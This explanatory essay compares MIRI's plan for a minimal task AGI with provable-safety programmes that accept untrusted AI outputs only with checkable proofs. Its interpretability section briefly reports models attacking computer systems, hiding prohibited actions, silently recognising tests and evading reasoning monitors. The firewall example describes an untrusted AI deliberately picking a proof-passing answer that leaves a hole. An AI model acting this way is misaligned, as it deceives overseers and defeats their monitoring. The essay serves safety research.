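# Narrow and Verified AI in Plans for Surviving Advanced AI: From One Decisive Act to Hardened Infrastructure

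## Two ways to use a restricted AI against the danger from AI

Several proposals for getting humanity safely past the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) rely on AI itself, under tight restrictions. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, hoped that a careful project would build a system with only the abilities it needed, understand it closely, and use it for one decisive job. From about 2022 other researchers, among them the physicist Max Tegmark and the software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple, proposed letting capable but untrusted AI systems write software, hardware designs and plans, accepting only those that come with a mathematical proof that a simple program can check, and using them to make the systems that society runs on much harder to attack. The same proofs might help rival states check that each is keeping an agreement.

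Both groups were preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Much of the worry about AGI concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he wanted only a powerful AGI that would do some decisive engineering job and not kill everyone. He was not asking for perfect goals or "provable" alignment, and he thought the field was not on course to meet even this lower standard.

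### Why one safe system is not enough

Suppose that one company builds an AGI that does what the company wants. Its competitors still have their own projects, and some of them will be more careless or less lucky. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, compares this situation to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, with red for the good ones and black for the bad. After an ordinary card, such as a chess program or a voice assistant, the dealing goes on as before until an ace turns up or a special card stops the deal or changes the mix. A safe AGI that its owners use only to run a business would also be an ordinary card.

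According to MIRI's governance researchers in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), racing and proliferation make the dealing more dangerous. Racing leaves developers less room for caution, and proliferation puts powerful models within reach of terrorists and rogue states. The research group Convergence Analysis points out in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* that AI also proliferates more easily than nuclear weapons did, because anyone who steals a trained model can copy it and some developers give theirs away.

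The *acute risk period* is MIRI's term for the time during which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe by building or misusing AGI. Its length matters as much as the danger in any single year. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through a century rises to about 90 per cent, but the chance of getting through a thousand years is only about 37 per cent.

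So a plan has to include what the safe system will be used for. A *theory of victory*, a phrase that comes from warfare, is an account of the steps by which the world gets from today to lasting safety from AI catastrophe. Convergence Analysis divides it into an endgame and a strategy. In the endgame, the risk is so low that the expected time to failure is hundreds or thousands of years, and humanity still has its options open. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every laboratory to stop voluntarily at once, and it must guide people's actions, which rules out hoping that some unforeseen technical barrier will stop AI progress. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, uses "strategic vision" for much the same idea and includes war and the concentration of power, alongside AI takeover, among the outcomes to avoid.

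Convergence Analysis compares three candidate strategies: a moratorium on advanced AI, an "AI Leviathan" (one well-controlled AI, or an agency that uses AI, with the power to enforce safety), and defensive acceleration, in which defensive uses of AI keep ahead of offensive ones. MIRI's 2017 plan is closest to the Leviathan, and the provable-safety programmes are closest to defensive acceleration. Neither match is exact, because MIRI left open which technology would end the risk period, and some advocates of provable safety also want to support the kind of agreement that a moratorium would need.

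### Proving something about a program

The provable-safety programmes depend on *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do.

Take a function that adds up a list of n numbers, which sit at positions 0 to n − 1 in the computer's memory. Something else comes straight after the last number, perhaps a password, so a function that reads position n may leak it. Here is the program:

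```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + list[i]
    i = i + 1
return total
```

The *specification* is the formal statement the program must meet. Here, i must be at least 0 and less than n whenever the program reads `list[i]`.

The *proof* uses a helper claim that i lies between 0 and n inclusive each time the computer reaches the `while` line. This is true the first time, because i is 0 and no list has a negative length. Suppose it is true on some visit and the loop continues. Then i is less than n, so the read falls inside the list. Adding 1 to i gives at most n, so the claim is still true on the next visit. The argument covers lists of every length, which testing could never do. If the programmer had typed `i <= n`, a common mistake, the proof would fail at the read, because i could equal n there.

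A *proof checker* is a small program that goes through such an argument and accepts it only if every step is valid, regardless of who or what wrote it and with what intentions. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for one. AI is useful here because finding a proof may take more intelligence than any human has, while checking it is easy. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) stresses that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

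Even in this toy example, the guarantee has limits. The specification covers only where the function may read. A function that ignores the list and returns zero would pass, and so would one that adds correctly and then sends the total to a stranger. The guarantee also holds in practice only if the checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the processor, the memory, and whatever part of the system supplies the value of n all work correctly. Together these are called the *trusted computing base*. Attackers do target it, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that were compromised by attacks on the physical properties of their hardware.

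### The two plans as chains of five links

Each plan needs a task for the AI, a reason to trust its work, an effect on the world, a position relative to rivals, and enough time.

MIRI (2017) set out its plan in a fundraising post, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. The AI would do a small set of concrete science and engineering jobs, enough to yield a technology that ends the acute risk period. An action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects in this way is a *pivotal act*. The developers would trust the system because they could account for the cognitive work that every part of it does. They would build a *minimal aligned AGI*, an aligned system with only the capabilities that the job requires. If the act succeeds, people would have a stable period in which to work out what they want from the future without a deadline. The project must be far enough ahead of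 its rivals to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. Researchers would also have to steer towards understandable designs long before anyone built the final system, because MIRI expected most kinds of AGI to be impossible to align after the fact without delays of several years.

In the provable-safety chain, the AI's task is to produce software, chip designs, control systems and plans in bulk, each with a proof. Trusting them means trusting the proof checker, the specification and the assumptions behind the specification. A component called a *gatekeeper* lets the AI's output take effect only if it comes with a valid guarantee. The main effect is *defensive hardening*, which makes infrastructure harder for any attacker, human or AI, to attack. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories and go on to the chips that run AGI. No single project has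 to be in the lead, but a great many organisations have to take part, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a technical solution is not enough unless the world adopts it. Every extra cost, delay or loss of performance compared with an unsafe approach (the *safety tax*) makes adoption harder. The hardened systems must also be in place before AI-equipped attackers overwhelm the old ones. The most prominent attempt, the *Safeguarded AI* programme, has £59m from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and ends in late 2027. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Ammann, expects the most consequential applications to come afterwards, from other people.

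MIRI's chain needs one organisation to meet nearly all of its requirements by having the understanding, the lead and the good intentions together, while the provable-safety chain depends on the owners of many computers, factories and laboratories, most of whom have never heard of the plan.

### What "narrow" can mean

People describe the AI in both plans as "narrow" or "limited", which can mislead because the description has at least three meanings here.

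An AI can be narrow in *ability*. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, can only play Go. The essay Keep the Future Human cites it as an example of AI that is "capable but narrow and very controllable".

An AI can also be narrow in the *task* that people assign to it, while being able to do much more. A *task AGI* carries out orders of limited scope and does not pursue open-ended goals. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that a bounded amount of effort is enough to complete each order. Given an order to paint one car pink, a well-behaved task AGI paints the car and stops, without looking for ways to make it pinker or for more cars to paint. MIRI wanted to keep the system's abilities to a minimum, but the minimum for a pivotal act is well beyond a system like AlphaGo, because most interesting things, according to Arbital, require general cognitive capabilities.

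Finally, an AI can be narrow in what it may *output*, with no limit on how clever it is. The extreme case, also from Arbital, is an oracle that may produce only proofs of theorems that people picked in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the people outside learn only that the theorem has a proof. Almost nothing harmful can get through a channel that small, but little that is useful can either, and the Arbital page records no obvious way to save the world with such a device. The provable-safety programmes widen the channel by letting people keep and use the program or design the AI produces. This provides the benefit, but it also lets the AI choose whatever the specification leaves open.

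### Verified AI and verified outputs

Labels such as "provably safe AI" also blur the difference between verifying an AI and verifying its output. Verifying an AI means proving something about the AI itself, for instance that a neural network will never act in a certain way on any input. The AI can stay a black box if the proof is only about its output, such as a program, design or plan.

Verifying an AGI itself looks very hard. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects doubts from several researchers, including Ben Goertzel, who questions whether "provably safe" AGI is feasible and adds that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Tegmark and Omohundro agree at least about neural networks, whose inner workings they call "far too messy" for easy verification. They expect such networks to discover algorithms and proofs, while ordinary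 checkable code does the work in deployment. Under the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the guarantee may cover the AI or only its output. When ARIA (2024) announced its programme, its chief executive, Ilan Gur, spoke of systems "whose outputs can be verified and relied upon".

How far this avoids Goertzel's objection depends on the kind of output. The list function's specification covers only what the program does inside the computer, but a plan for running a power grid has to be judged by its effects on the grid. A proof about those effects needs a *world model*, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world responds to a system's actions, and that model can be wrong.

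The distinction no longer holds when the output is an agent. In 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, asked how an AI system could help to "ethically end the acute risk period". MIRI had the same aim but a different source of trust. His answer involved a verified policy (a set of rules for action) that would operate in the world, possibly for decades. One commenter replied that finding such a policy is "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI", though he thought a formal statement of what to prove would still be valuable. The objection is much weaker against a verified operating system, which does not plan anything.

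### Chronology

- December 2017: MIRI publishes its plan for a minimal aligned AGI.
- December 2022: davidad's outline is in circulation.
- Mid-2023: MIRI starts to turn from technical research to policy.
- September 2023: Tegmark and Omohundro publish their manifesto.
- February 2024: Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the first thesis of ARIA's programme.
- May 2024: Dalrymple and colleagues define "guaranteed safe AI".
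- May 2025: MIRI's governance team comes out for an international halt to frontier AI.
- November 2025: ARIA changes course because frontier AI has moved faster than it expected, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).
- May 2026: Ammann's new thesis puts cybersecurity first.

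## MIRI's plan: a minimal system, closely understood, for one decisive task

To reason backwards from a good long-run future, MIRI's staff asked what would most likely have led to it, and repeated the question until they reached something that people could already work on. MIRI published the answer as eight steps, each of which depends on the one below it:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about. Nobody can say much yet about what that future looks like, and anyone who hurried to lock in their own version would probably make catastrophic mistakes. People therefore need time.
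2. They get a stable period, in which they can improve their judgement and solve the harder problem of aligning AGIs that act entirely on their own. No period is stable while any careless project might cause a catastrophe.
3. So somebody must first end the acute risk period. MIRI put this ahead of the big questions about values because it expected people who settle such questions under time pressure to settle them very badly.
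4. A new technology makes it possible to end the risk. MIRI thought that several would do. The difficulty is getting one soon enough.
5. An AGI does the science and engineering behind that technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the risk period, so the quickest route to the technology goes through AGI.
6. The AGI is aligned and has only the abilities that the job requires. Alignment already looked very hard, and MIRI expected every extra ability to make it harder.
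7. A trustworthy project has a technical lead over its rivals and a thorough understanding of its own system. Without the lead it has no time for safety work, and without the understanding it cannot tell whether the system is aligned.
8. Researchers steer towards designs that people can understand, long before anyone builds the final system, because developers could not add the understanding to most designs later without years of delay.

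MIRI wanted the project in step 7 to keep its research secret and secure, have trustworthy people in command, serve the common good, think about failure as good security engineers do, put alignment first, and have enough money and staff to do so. MIRI did not believe any existing project met every condition, though it saw various ways one might.

The list describes what MIRI considered the most likely route to success, assuming things turn out well. It is not a forecast, because the most likely route can still be improbable. If, purely for illustration, each of seven requirements had a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all seven would hold only about 8 per cent of the time (0.7^7). The list is also not MIRI's own schedule, because MIRI was not setting out to build the AGI. Its research served the last step. By clearing up confusions about how reasoning in the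 real world works, MIRI hoped to help developers choose AGI designs that they could explain.

In the phrase "minimal aligned AGI", "minimal" describes the system's abilities. MIRI added a correction to the post after some readers took the phrase to mean a *minimally aligned* AGI, one given just enough safety work before being switched on. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority and build in far more safety than they expected to need. Its staff also wanted a design that would fail safely even if the AI proved much cleverer than its builders intended. They preferred an AI that never looks for solutions to problems outside its job over one that looks and fails because it has too little hardware.

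### Why a bounded job might be easier

Arbital contrasts a task AGI with a *sovereign*, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. It gives several reasons why a task AGI might be easier to align. A task AGI can ask its users what they mean before and during a job, if it notices the ambiguity. The job ends, and developers can limit the AI's power to what the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. People also have less to explain, because telling an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard but probably easier than describing everything humans value.

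According to Arbital, moving from a sovereign to a task AGI might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The move also creates more temptation, because the users of a task AGI can abuse their position every time they give it an order, while the makers of a sovereign can do so mainly while they are building it. Yudkowsky also worried that researchers who think only about task AGIs tend to drop problems from their list too early, so he advised them to write down all the problems of a sovereign first and then check which ones get easier.

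MIRI's researchers often used a test task to discuss what remains. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level but not necessarily at the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Nobody knows how to make such a pair today, so an AI that can do it is powerful enough to be dangerous. The hard part for its developers is getting it to do the task in an acceptable way and then stop.

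This is hard partly because a bounded goal does not guarantee bounded effort. Suppose the AI scores 1 if the strawberries are on the plate tomorrow and 0 if they are not, and picks the plan with the highest expected score. The expected score is then the probability that the strawberries are there. If a simple plan gives 0.99, posting guards around the plate might give 0.999, and taking control of everyone who might eat a strawberry might give slightly more, so the AI always has some reason to do more. *Mild optimization* is the open problem of building an AI that does not try that hard. Telling it to accept any plan with a probability of at least 0.99 removes the pressure to do more, but the drastic plans also pass that test, so the developers still need the AI to prefer the modest one.

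The developers also need a way to keep side effects small, which Arbital calls *low impact*. Every action has countless effects, and they cannot list the bad ones in advance. Telling the AI to minimise its total impact may be worse than giving it no such instruction, because a powerful system could rearrange much of the world to keep some measure of "impact" low. The developers also need *task identification*, a way to pin down which outcome the users mean. In Arbital's example, the AI is given a handful of burritos and should draw a simple boundary around "burrito" that lets in as little as possible, so that the next thing it makes is certainly a burrito and not something that only resembles the examples in the ways it happened to measure.

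Asking the users creates its own problems. An AI that chooses explanations by how well users receive them is optimising their reactions, and the explanation they approve most quickly may not be the most accurate. Arbital therefore lists "explaining things to programmers" among the unsolved problems, alongside transparency and designing questions that don't manipulate the person answering.

Some people have doubted whether the strawberry task is a fair test. About 1.8 people die every second, so an AI that cared about human life might refuse both to make fruit and to stand idle afterward. Passing the test could therefore be harder than the alignment humanity needs. A more theoretical doubt is that an AI that works out what people want and acts on it could be easier to specify than one that completes a task with "no undesirable side effects". What an agent wants may have a short mathematical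 description, while "no undesirable side effects" depends on a great many human judgements.

Yudkowsky's answer to the theoretical point was that developers would have to learn human wishes from data gathered while the AI was weak, then rely on what they had learned when it was strong, in situations no human rater had judged and with raters the AI could fool. There is also a practical answer, which seems stronger to me because it does not depend on which problem is mathematically neater. The first AGI project may have only months or a few years before others catch up. If it tried to build in everything people value in that time and got it 95 per cent right, the result might be a far worse future than one produced by a strawberry-maker that was 95 per cent right.

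### Must a person give every order?

In the comments on Arbital's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a task AGI would work at a large disadvantage because it would have to wait for human instructions on every medium-term or long-term decision. The people giving them would want advice from other AI systems, which would need instructions too, so the human effort could grow exponentially rather than just a hundredfold.

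Christiano preferred an AI that predicts what a person would tell it. He suggested starting with any task AGI that works safely with human involvement and changing it to consult a person only occasionally. The rest of the time, it would guess what the person would have said and act on the guess. The changed system should fail catastrophically only if the original would have done so or if a guess is wrong. He also thought wrong guesses would seldom be deadly, because predicting that people will not order their own deaths does not require a subtle grasp of human values.

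Yudkowsky replied that the guesses left a great deal unstated. An AI can make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making on society. It only has to avoid needless side effects and report the large ones it expects, so that a person can check them. He thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than this sort of AI, and he saw no reason why the task AGI should need more computing power.

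He gave two examples of how prediction could fail. In one, a person can see into ten barrels and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI guesses that the tenth does too, but it holds white ones. The guess is reasonable given the data, but the person sees it as an obvious and serious mistake. In the other example, a person would raise some vital point in about one round of instructions out of a hundred. The best guess in any single round is that the person will not raise it, so a system that always makes the best guess never predicts the point.

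By the end of their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than they had seemed to. Yudkowsky mostly agreed that most of the human involvement could be removed if the AI could predict its users accurately and without gaps at the moments that matter, but he did not expect the AIs that people should build first to predict users that well. Christiano cared about the point mainly because it would give researchers a clear path from a safe task AGI to one that needed little supervision.

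Nobody has tested either system at the relevant level of ability. But the extra labour that Christiano described would hurt some users much more than others. A company with competitors makes decisions all day, and every delay would put it at a disadvantage. Practice has so far supported him on this point. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes AI agents that already work autonomously on open-ended tasks, with tools, web access and the ability to run code. MIRI's project, by contrast, would have needed only enough orders to do one job, and could have waited for each of them.

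### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

MIRI did not commit to one task, but Arbital gives an example of the kind it had in mind. The users instruct a task AGI to build a device that scans human brains and runs them on a computer at high speed, with as little error as possible. The AI has extensive knowledge of matter, perhaps enough to build machines out of individual molecules, but its designers have restricted it from modelling human minds in detail, which should make it harder for the AI to manipulate its users. It must also do this without running whole human brains as tests. The users then upload fifty willing researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

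Fifty people at that speed do 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. The way the work is arranged matters more than the total. If 500,000 ordinary researchers worked for a year, they would do the same amount of work, but no line of thought could be more than a year long, whereas each uploaded researcher has 10,000 years. One day outside gives them about 27 years. In less than four days, they could finish a century of unhurried work, in which each idea builds on the last and people have time to check it.

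In the card game that Arbital uses to describe AI development, a success of this kind would be like changing the aces left in the deck from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red. The researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail, and other laboratories would carry on in the meantime, but the people working on safety would no longer have to keep pace with everyone else. Nobody else would have uploads, so this would not be one small contribution among many similar ones. This is why Arbital counts the act as pivotal, under a test discussed in a later section.

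The arithmetic overstates the plan's benefit in one way, because the researchers think faster but the outside world does not speed up. If they trained a large AI model and the training took a week of outside time, the wait would feel to them like 192 years. The gain is therefore greatest for mathematics and theory, and much smaller for the experimental work that makes up most of today's AI research. MIRI thought the missing piece was mainly theoretical, which helps explain why it found the example attractive.

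The users give only one order, but to carry it out the AI has to invent technology that no human laboratory has come close to developing. Arbital lists the last part of the job as a separate unsolved problem, because nobody knows how to tell an AI which brain simulations are accurate enough for the simulated person to stay sane.

### What the developers would have to know

An AI like that could do enormous damage, so its developers would need good reason to trust it. MIRI compared the assurance it wanted with that of well-built secure software, whose developers can give a security expert a simple account of why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. In MIRI's view, the AGI's developers should know which problem each part of the system is working on, how the parts interact, and where all of the "AGI-grade computation" (thinking powerful enough to be dangerous) goes. They should write down and check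 every basic assumption behind their case for safety, and change the system only in ways that keep their account complete.

Meeting this demanding standard would not prove the system safe. A machine can check that the list-adding program never reads past the end of the list, because somebody has stated that requirement exactly. No one could write such an exact requirement for "cure cancer safely". MIRI wanted people to understand the system well enough to explain why it would behave safely, and to state their assumptions openly so that others could challenge them. Yudkowsky later wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI for a pivotal task if the chance of its killing more than a billion people was under 50 per cent. He thought that most of the difficulty lay in getting the risk below near-certainty at all, and that a project that managed this could probably reach 5 per cent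 with slightly more effort.

MIRI did not expect ordinary AI development to provide that understanding, so it worked on what it called *highly reliable agent designs*. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the goal as theoretical knowledge of how to build agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers never imagined. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* refers readers to an account of the motivation for this work by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher.

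Taylor distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning inside parts they don't understand. AlphaGo's designers, for example, understood how it searched through possible moves and how they had trained it, but they could not explain, step by step, how its neural network judged a position. The argument is that an AI capable of a pivotal act must be good at predicting the results of its actions and choosing between them. Ordinary development will put this skill in the parts nobody understands, along with a goal that no one chose and that will probably conflict with human interests. The first AIs capable of pivotal acts would then cause the catastrophe.

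People questioned the first premise most. AlphaGo is excellent at weighing the consequences of moves without representing the physical world at all, so perhaps an AI for a pivotal act could also plan within a few limited domains and leave the rest to people. But such a team of people and tools might need far more labour, and might plan less well, than an AI that does the whole job. The premise about goals is also open to doubt, because training might push the hidden part towards roughly the goal that the developers wanted. Even if the whole argument is right, a theory of good reasoning would solve only part of the problem, because developers who could see exactly how their AI planned would still have to give it the right goal.

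A task AGI might let developers avoid some of the hardest theoretical questions. Also, if each of its parts is small enough, perhaps none of them will ever learn to plan on its own account.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, thought this theory was needed to build an AI whose planning happens where people can see it, but not to build a powerful AI. He said he would have worried less if he thought powerful AI required the theory, because ignorance would have held everyone back. His view that it wasn't required has held up well, since companies went on to build very capable systems without any such theory.

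MIRI's theoretical work was itself moving away from proof in these years. Its researchers had studied idealised agents that act on what they can prove, for instance about one another's behaviour. By 2017, MIRI reported, they were using probability and fixed points, a mathematical tool for situations in which agents' beliefs depend on each other, where they had previously used provability. These methods had produced most of their progress on one central problem, how an agent can trust a successor that is cleverer than it is and whose reasoning it therefore cannot follow in detail. The change concerned how a theoretical agent reasons, not how developers would certify a real one, but it fits the rest of MIRI's plan, which aimed at understanding and used proofs where they helped.

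Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, expressed "strong reservations" about MIRI's research when it gave MIRI a grant, but later gave it much more money. The person who led the foundation's technical AI safety work recalled these reservations in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*.

### How much of a system can developers explain today?

*Interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, is the obvious place to look for the kind of understanding MIRI asked for. For years, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic pursued something close to it. The team wanted to break a network down into parts that people could understand and then describe how those parts produce the network's behaviour.

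*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that the team had shifted to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because complete explanations have proved difficult, and partly because the problems have become urgent. Models from Anthropic and other developers have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and researchers need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

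New tools for reading a model's internal state are useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns this state, a long list of numbers, into ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to describe the list in words, a second copy learns to rebuild the list from the description, and training rewards both when the rebuilt list matches the original. Anthropic used the tool when it examined its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate exercise, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

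The descriptions cannot be taken as a full account of the model's thinking. Training rewards them for containing enough information to rebuild the numbers. It does not directly reward them for being true or complete. Anthropic uses monitors based on this kind of translation, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Although reading some of a model's suspicious thoughts can reveal misbehaviour, MIRI wanted developers to be able to say that the model had no such thoughts and explain why.

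Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field gave up on direct explanation too early. Researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron because they run out of room. Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of that layer easy to interpret. He now thinks that people can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

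If he is right, MIRI's standard is closer to achievable than it looked. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and knowing what most neurons respond to still falls short of knowing the whole system's goal or why it will never do the wrong thing. Even a small share of unexplained neurons matters, because MIRI's requirement covered all of the dangerous computation, and some of it could be in those neurons.

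The task is also getting harder in another way. Today's models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. But Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says many monitoring methods are new and their limits are poorly understood.

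On the evidence of 2026, no leading company could meet the understanding requirement for its best model, partly because of how companies train these models. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to improve a score, with no check on whether people can still explain the result. MIRI's rule was that developers should allow only changes they could explain.

### Why MIRI gave the plan up

MIRI had anticipated this, and responded in 2017 by starting a new line of research. It looked for foundations for AI that would not rely on gradient descent (the automatic, step-by-step adjustment that produces today's networks) and would make parts of the AI's thinking transparent from the start. MIRI's spending rose from about $1.9m in 2017 to more than $7.4m in 2020, partly because it moved out of its Berkeley office during the pandemic.

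In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares writes that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He could not tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He was clearer that the work was moving too slowly to matter in time, since AGI might be close and the problem looked very difficult. MIRI had kept most of this research private, so outsiders have little evidence for judging it themselves.

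Soares's ratings of previous years' results had suggested uneven progress. On a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), he gave a 5 to 2016 work on reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, a 2 to work on telling an AI what to value, and a 1 to work on making AI tolerant of human error. The last two areas are the closest to building a safe task AGI, and he expected only limited progress in both in 2017.

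One failed attempt at step 8 does not refute the step, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory in 2020. But researchers were supposed to steer towards understandable designs before anyone built the dangerous ones. By 2026 the most capable systems rested on the foundations that MIRI had wanted to avoid, and a new approach would have to start from scratch and overtake them.

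MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would now probably take priority over research. Until recently, it had put much more hope in some solution that used aligned AI than in an international agreement, which had always looked very hard to get. It changed its mind for two reasons. First, it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Second, politicians and the public had responded to warnings about extinction much more sensibly than MIRI had expected.

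Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the decision. She thought that research was still what the organisation did best in the longer run, and that it should do more of the technical work regulators need, such as safety standards. A commenter on the announcement questioned the pessimism behind it, estimating that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity made it unnecessary, so slow progress with the wrong concepts is little evidence of how fast progress will be with the right ones. This is a fair reason for more people to try, but a weaker reason to expect an answer before AGI arrives, because nobody can plan when such a discovery will happen.

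MIRI still wanted a good long-run future, a stable period in which to work towards it, and an early end to the acute risk period, but it changed the means. The 2017 plan had an AGI invent a technology, while the new one has governments agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. Soares and Yudkowsky also kept a version of the fifty-researcher idea. According to MIRI, both think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first make people smarter, perhaps by uploading them, and leave the problem to them.

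## Trusting the output and not the AI: how machine-checked guarantees work

MIRI wanted developers to understand their AI well enough to explain why it would behave safely, whereas the provable-safety researchers are willing to use an AI that nobody understands. People still have to understand the statement that the AI must prove, the assumptions behind it, and the short program that checks the proof.

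### Why checking is easier than finding

To find out whether 8,051 is prime, a person can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and won't find a divisor until they reach 83. Someone who is told that 83 × 97 = 8,051 can settle the question with one multiplication, whether or not they trust the source. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. If a 600-digit number is the product of two well-chosen primes, a laptop can multiply them instantly, but no published method would let it find them within a human lifetime.

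Proofs about programs are also harder to find than to check. In the list-adding program, the inventive step was the helper claim that i lies between 0 and n, and the rest was mechanical. A proof about an operating system may need thousands of such claims. The AI can look for them by any means, including hunches that nobody can explain, because a bad claim fails the check. In his 2022 outline, davidad wanted AI systems to supply hunches that could affect how long the checking took but never whether the result was correct.

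ARIA's first thesis, by Dalrymple, uses the broader term *proof certificate* for anything that lets a very simple algorithm confirm an answer. For a control system, such as one that keeps a power grid stable, the certificate can be a formula that works roughly like height in a bowl. If the "height" falls from every possible state, the grid must settle at the bottom. People may be unable to work out such a formula by hand for a complicated system, but a neural network can learn one. The checker then only has to confirm that the height falls everywhere, which takes much less work than finding the formula, as Ammann's thesis of May 2026 points out.

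This protects people only against false proofs. The checker will also reject a good program if the AI could not find a proof or withheld one. People then lose a useful program without having installed a dangerous one.

Dalrymple and colleagues thought developers might also keep the searching AI fairly harmless by training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it only add proved facts to a library. In its first thesis, ARIA planned to adapt general frontier models instead. These contain a great deal of knowledge about people and the world, so safety depends more on the check.

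### A correct proof and a successful attack

Suppose a water company wants to stop outsiders from operating its pumps. The pump controller shares a network with a web server that shows staff the current readings. The company's engineers settle on a specification: the firewall must never deliver a packet (a small unit of network traffic) from the internet to the controller. They give this to an untrusted AI, which returns three rules and a proof:

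```
1. allow   internet     ->  web server
2. block   internet     ->  controller
3. allow   web server   ->  controller
```

The proof is short. Any packet from the internet to the controller matches rule 2 and no other rule, so the firewall drops it. The checker accepts the proof and the company installs the firewall. If the AI had written "allow" in rule 2, the checker would have rejected the proof, the company would not have installed the firewall, and the AI would have had to try again.

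An attacker now sends the web server a request, which rule 1 allows, and uses a flaw in the server's software to take it over. From the web server, the attacker orders the controller to open a valve, which rule 3 allows. No packet has gone directly from the internet to the controller, so the firewall has met its specification and the proof is still correct. But the engineers wrote a rule about single packets when they cared about chains of packets.

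The engineers can write a stronger specification that forbids any chain of deliveries that starts on the internet and ends with a command that changes a pump, even if the attacker controls every machine along the way. The old rules violate it, so the AI has to produce a firewall that lets the web server ask for readings and do nothing else. But an attacker who controls the web server can still show the staff false readings that lead them to open the valve themselves. To rule that out, the engineers would need to describe how staff react to what they see on a screen, which no statement about packets can do. A firewall that blocks all traffic would also meet both the old and new specifications, but it would leave the staff with no readings.

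A careless engineer might have left the same hole by accident, but an AI could deliberately pick a rule set that has the hole from all those that pass. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests limiting this freedom by also requiring a proof that no other solution exists. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. If eight solutions would pass, its choice among them could carry three bits. This works for a question with a single answer, but there are a vast number of ways to write any sizeable program. Ammann's weaker alternative, a cap on how much information the choice can carry, is more realistic for software but still leaves the AI some freedom.

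### Who checks the specification?

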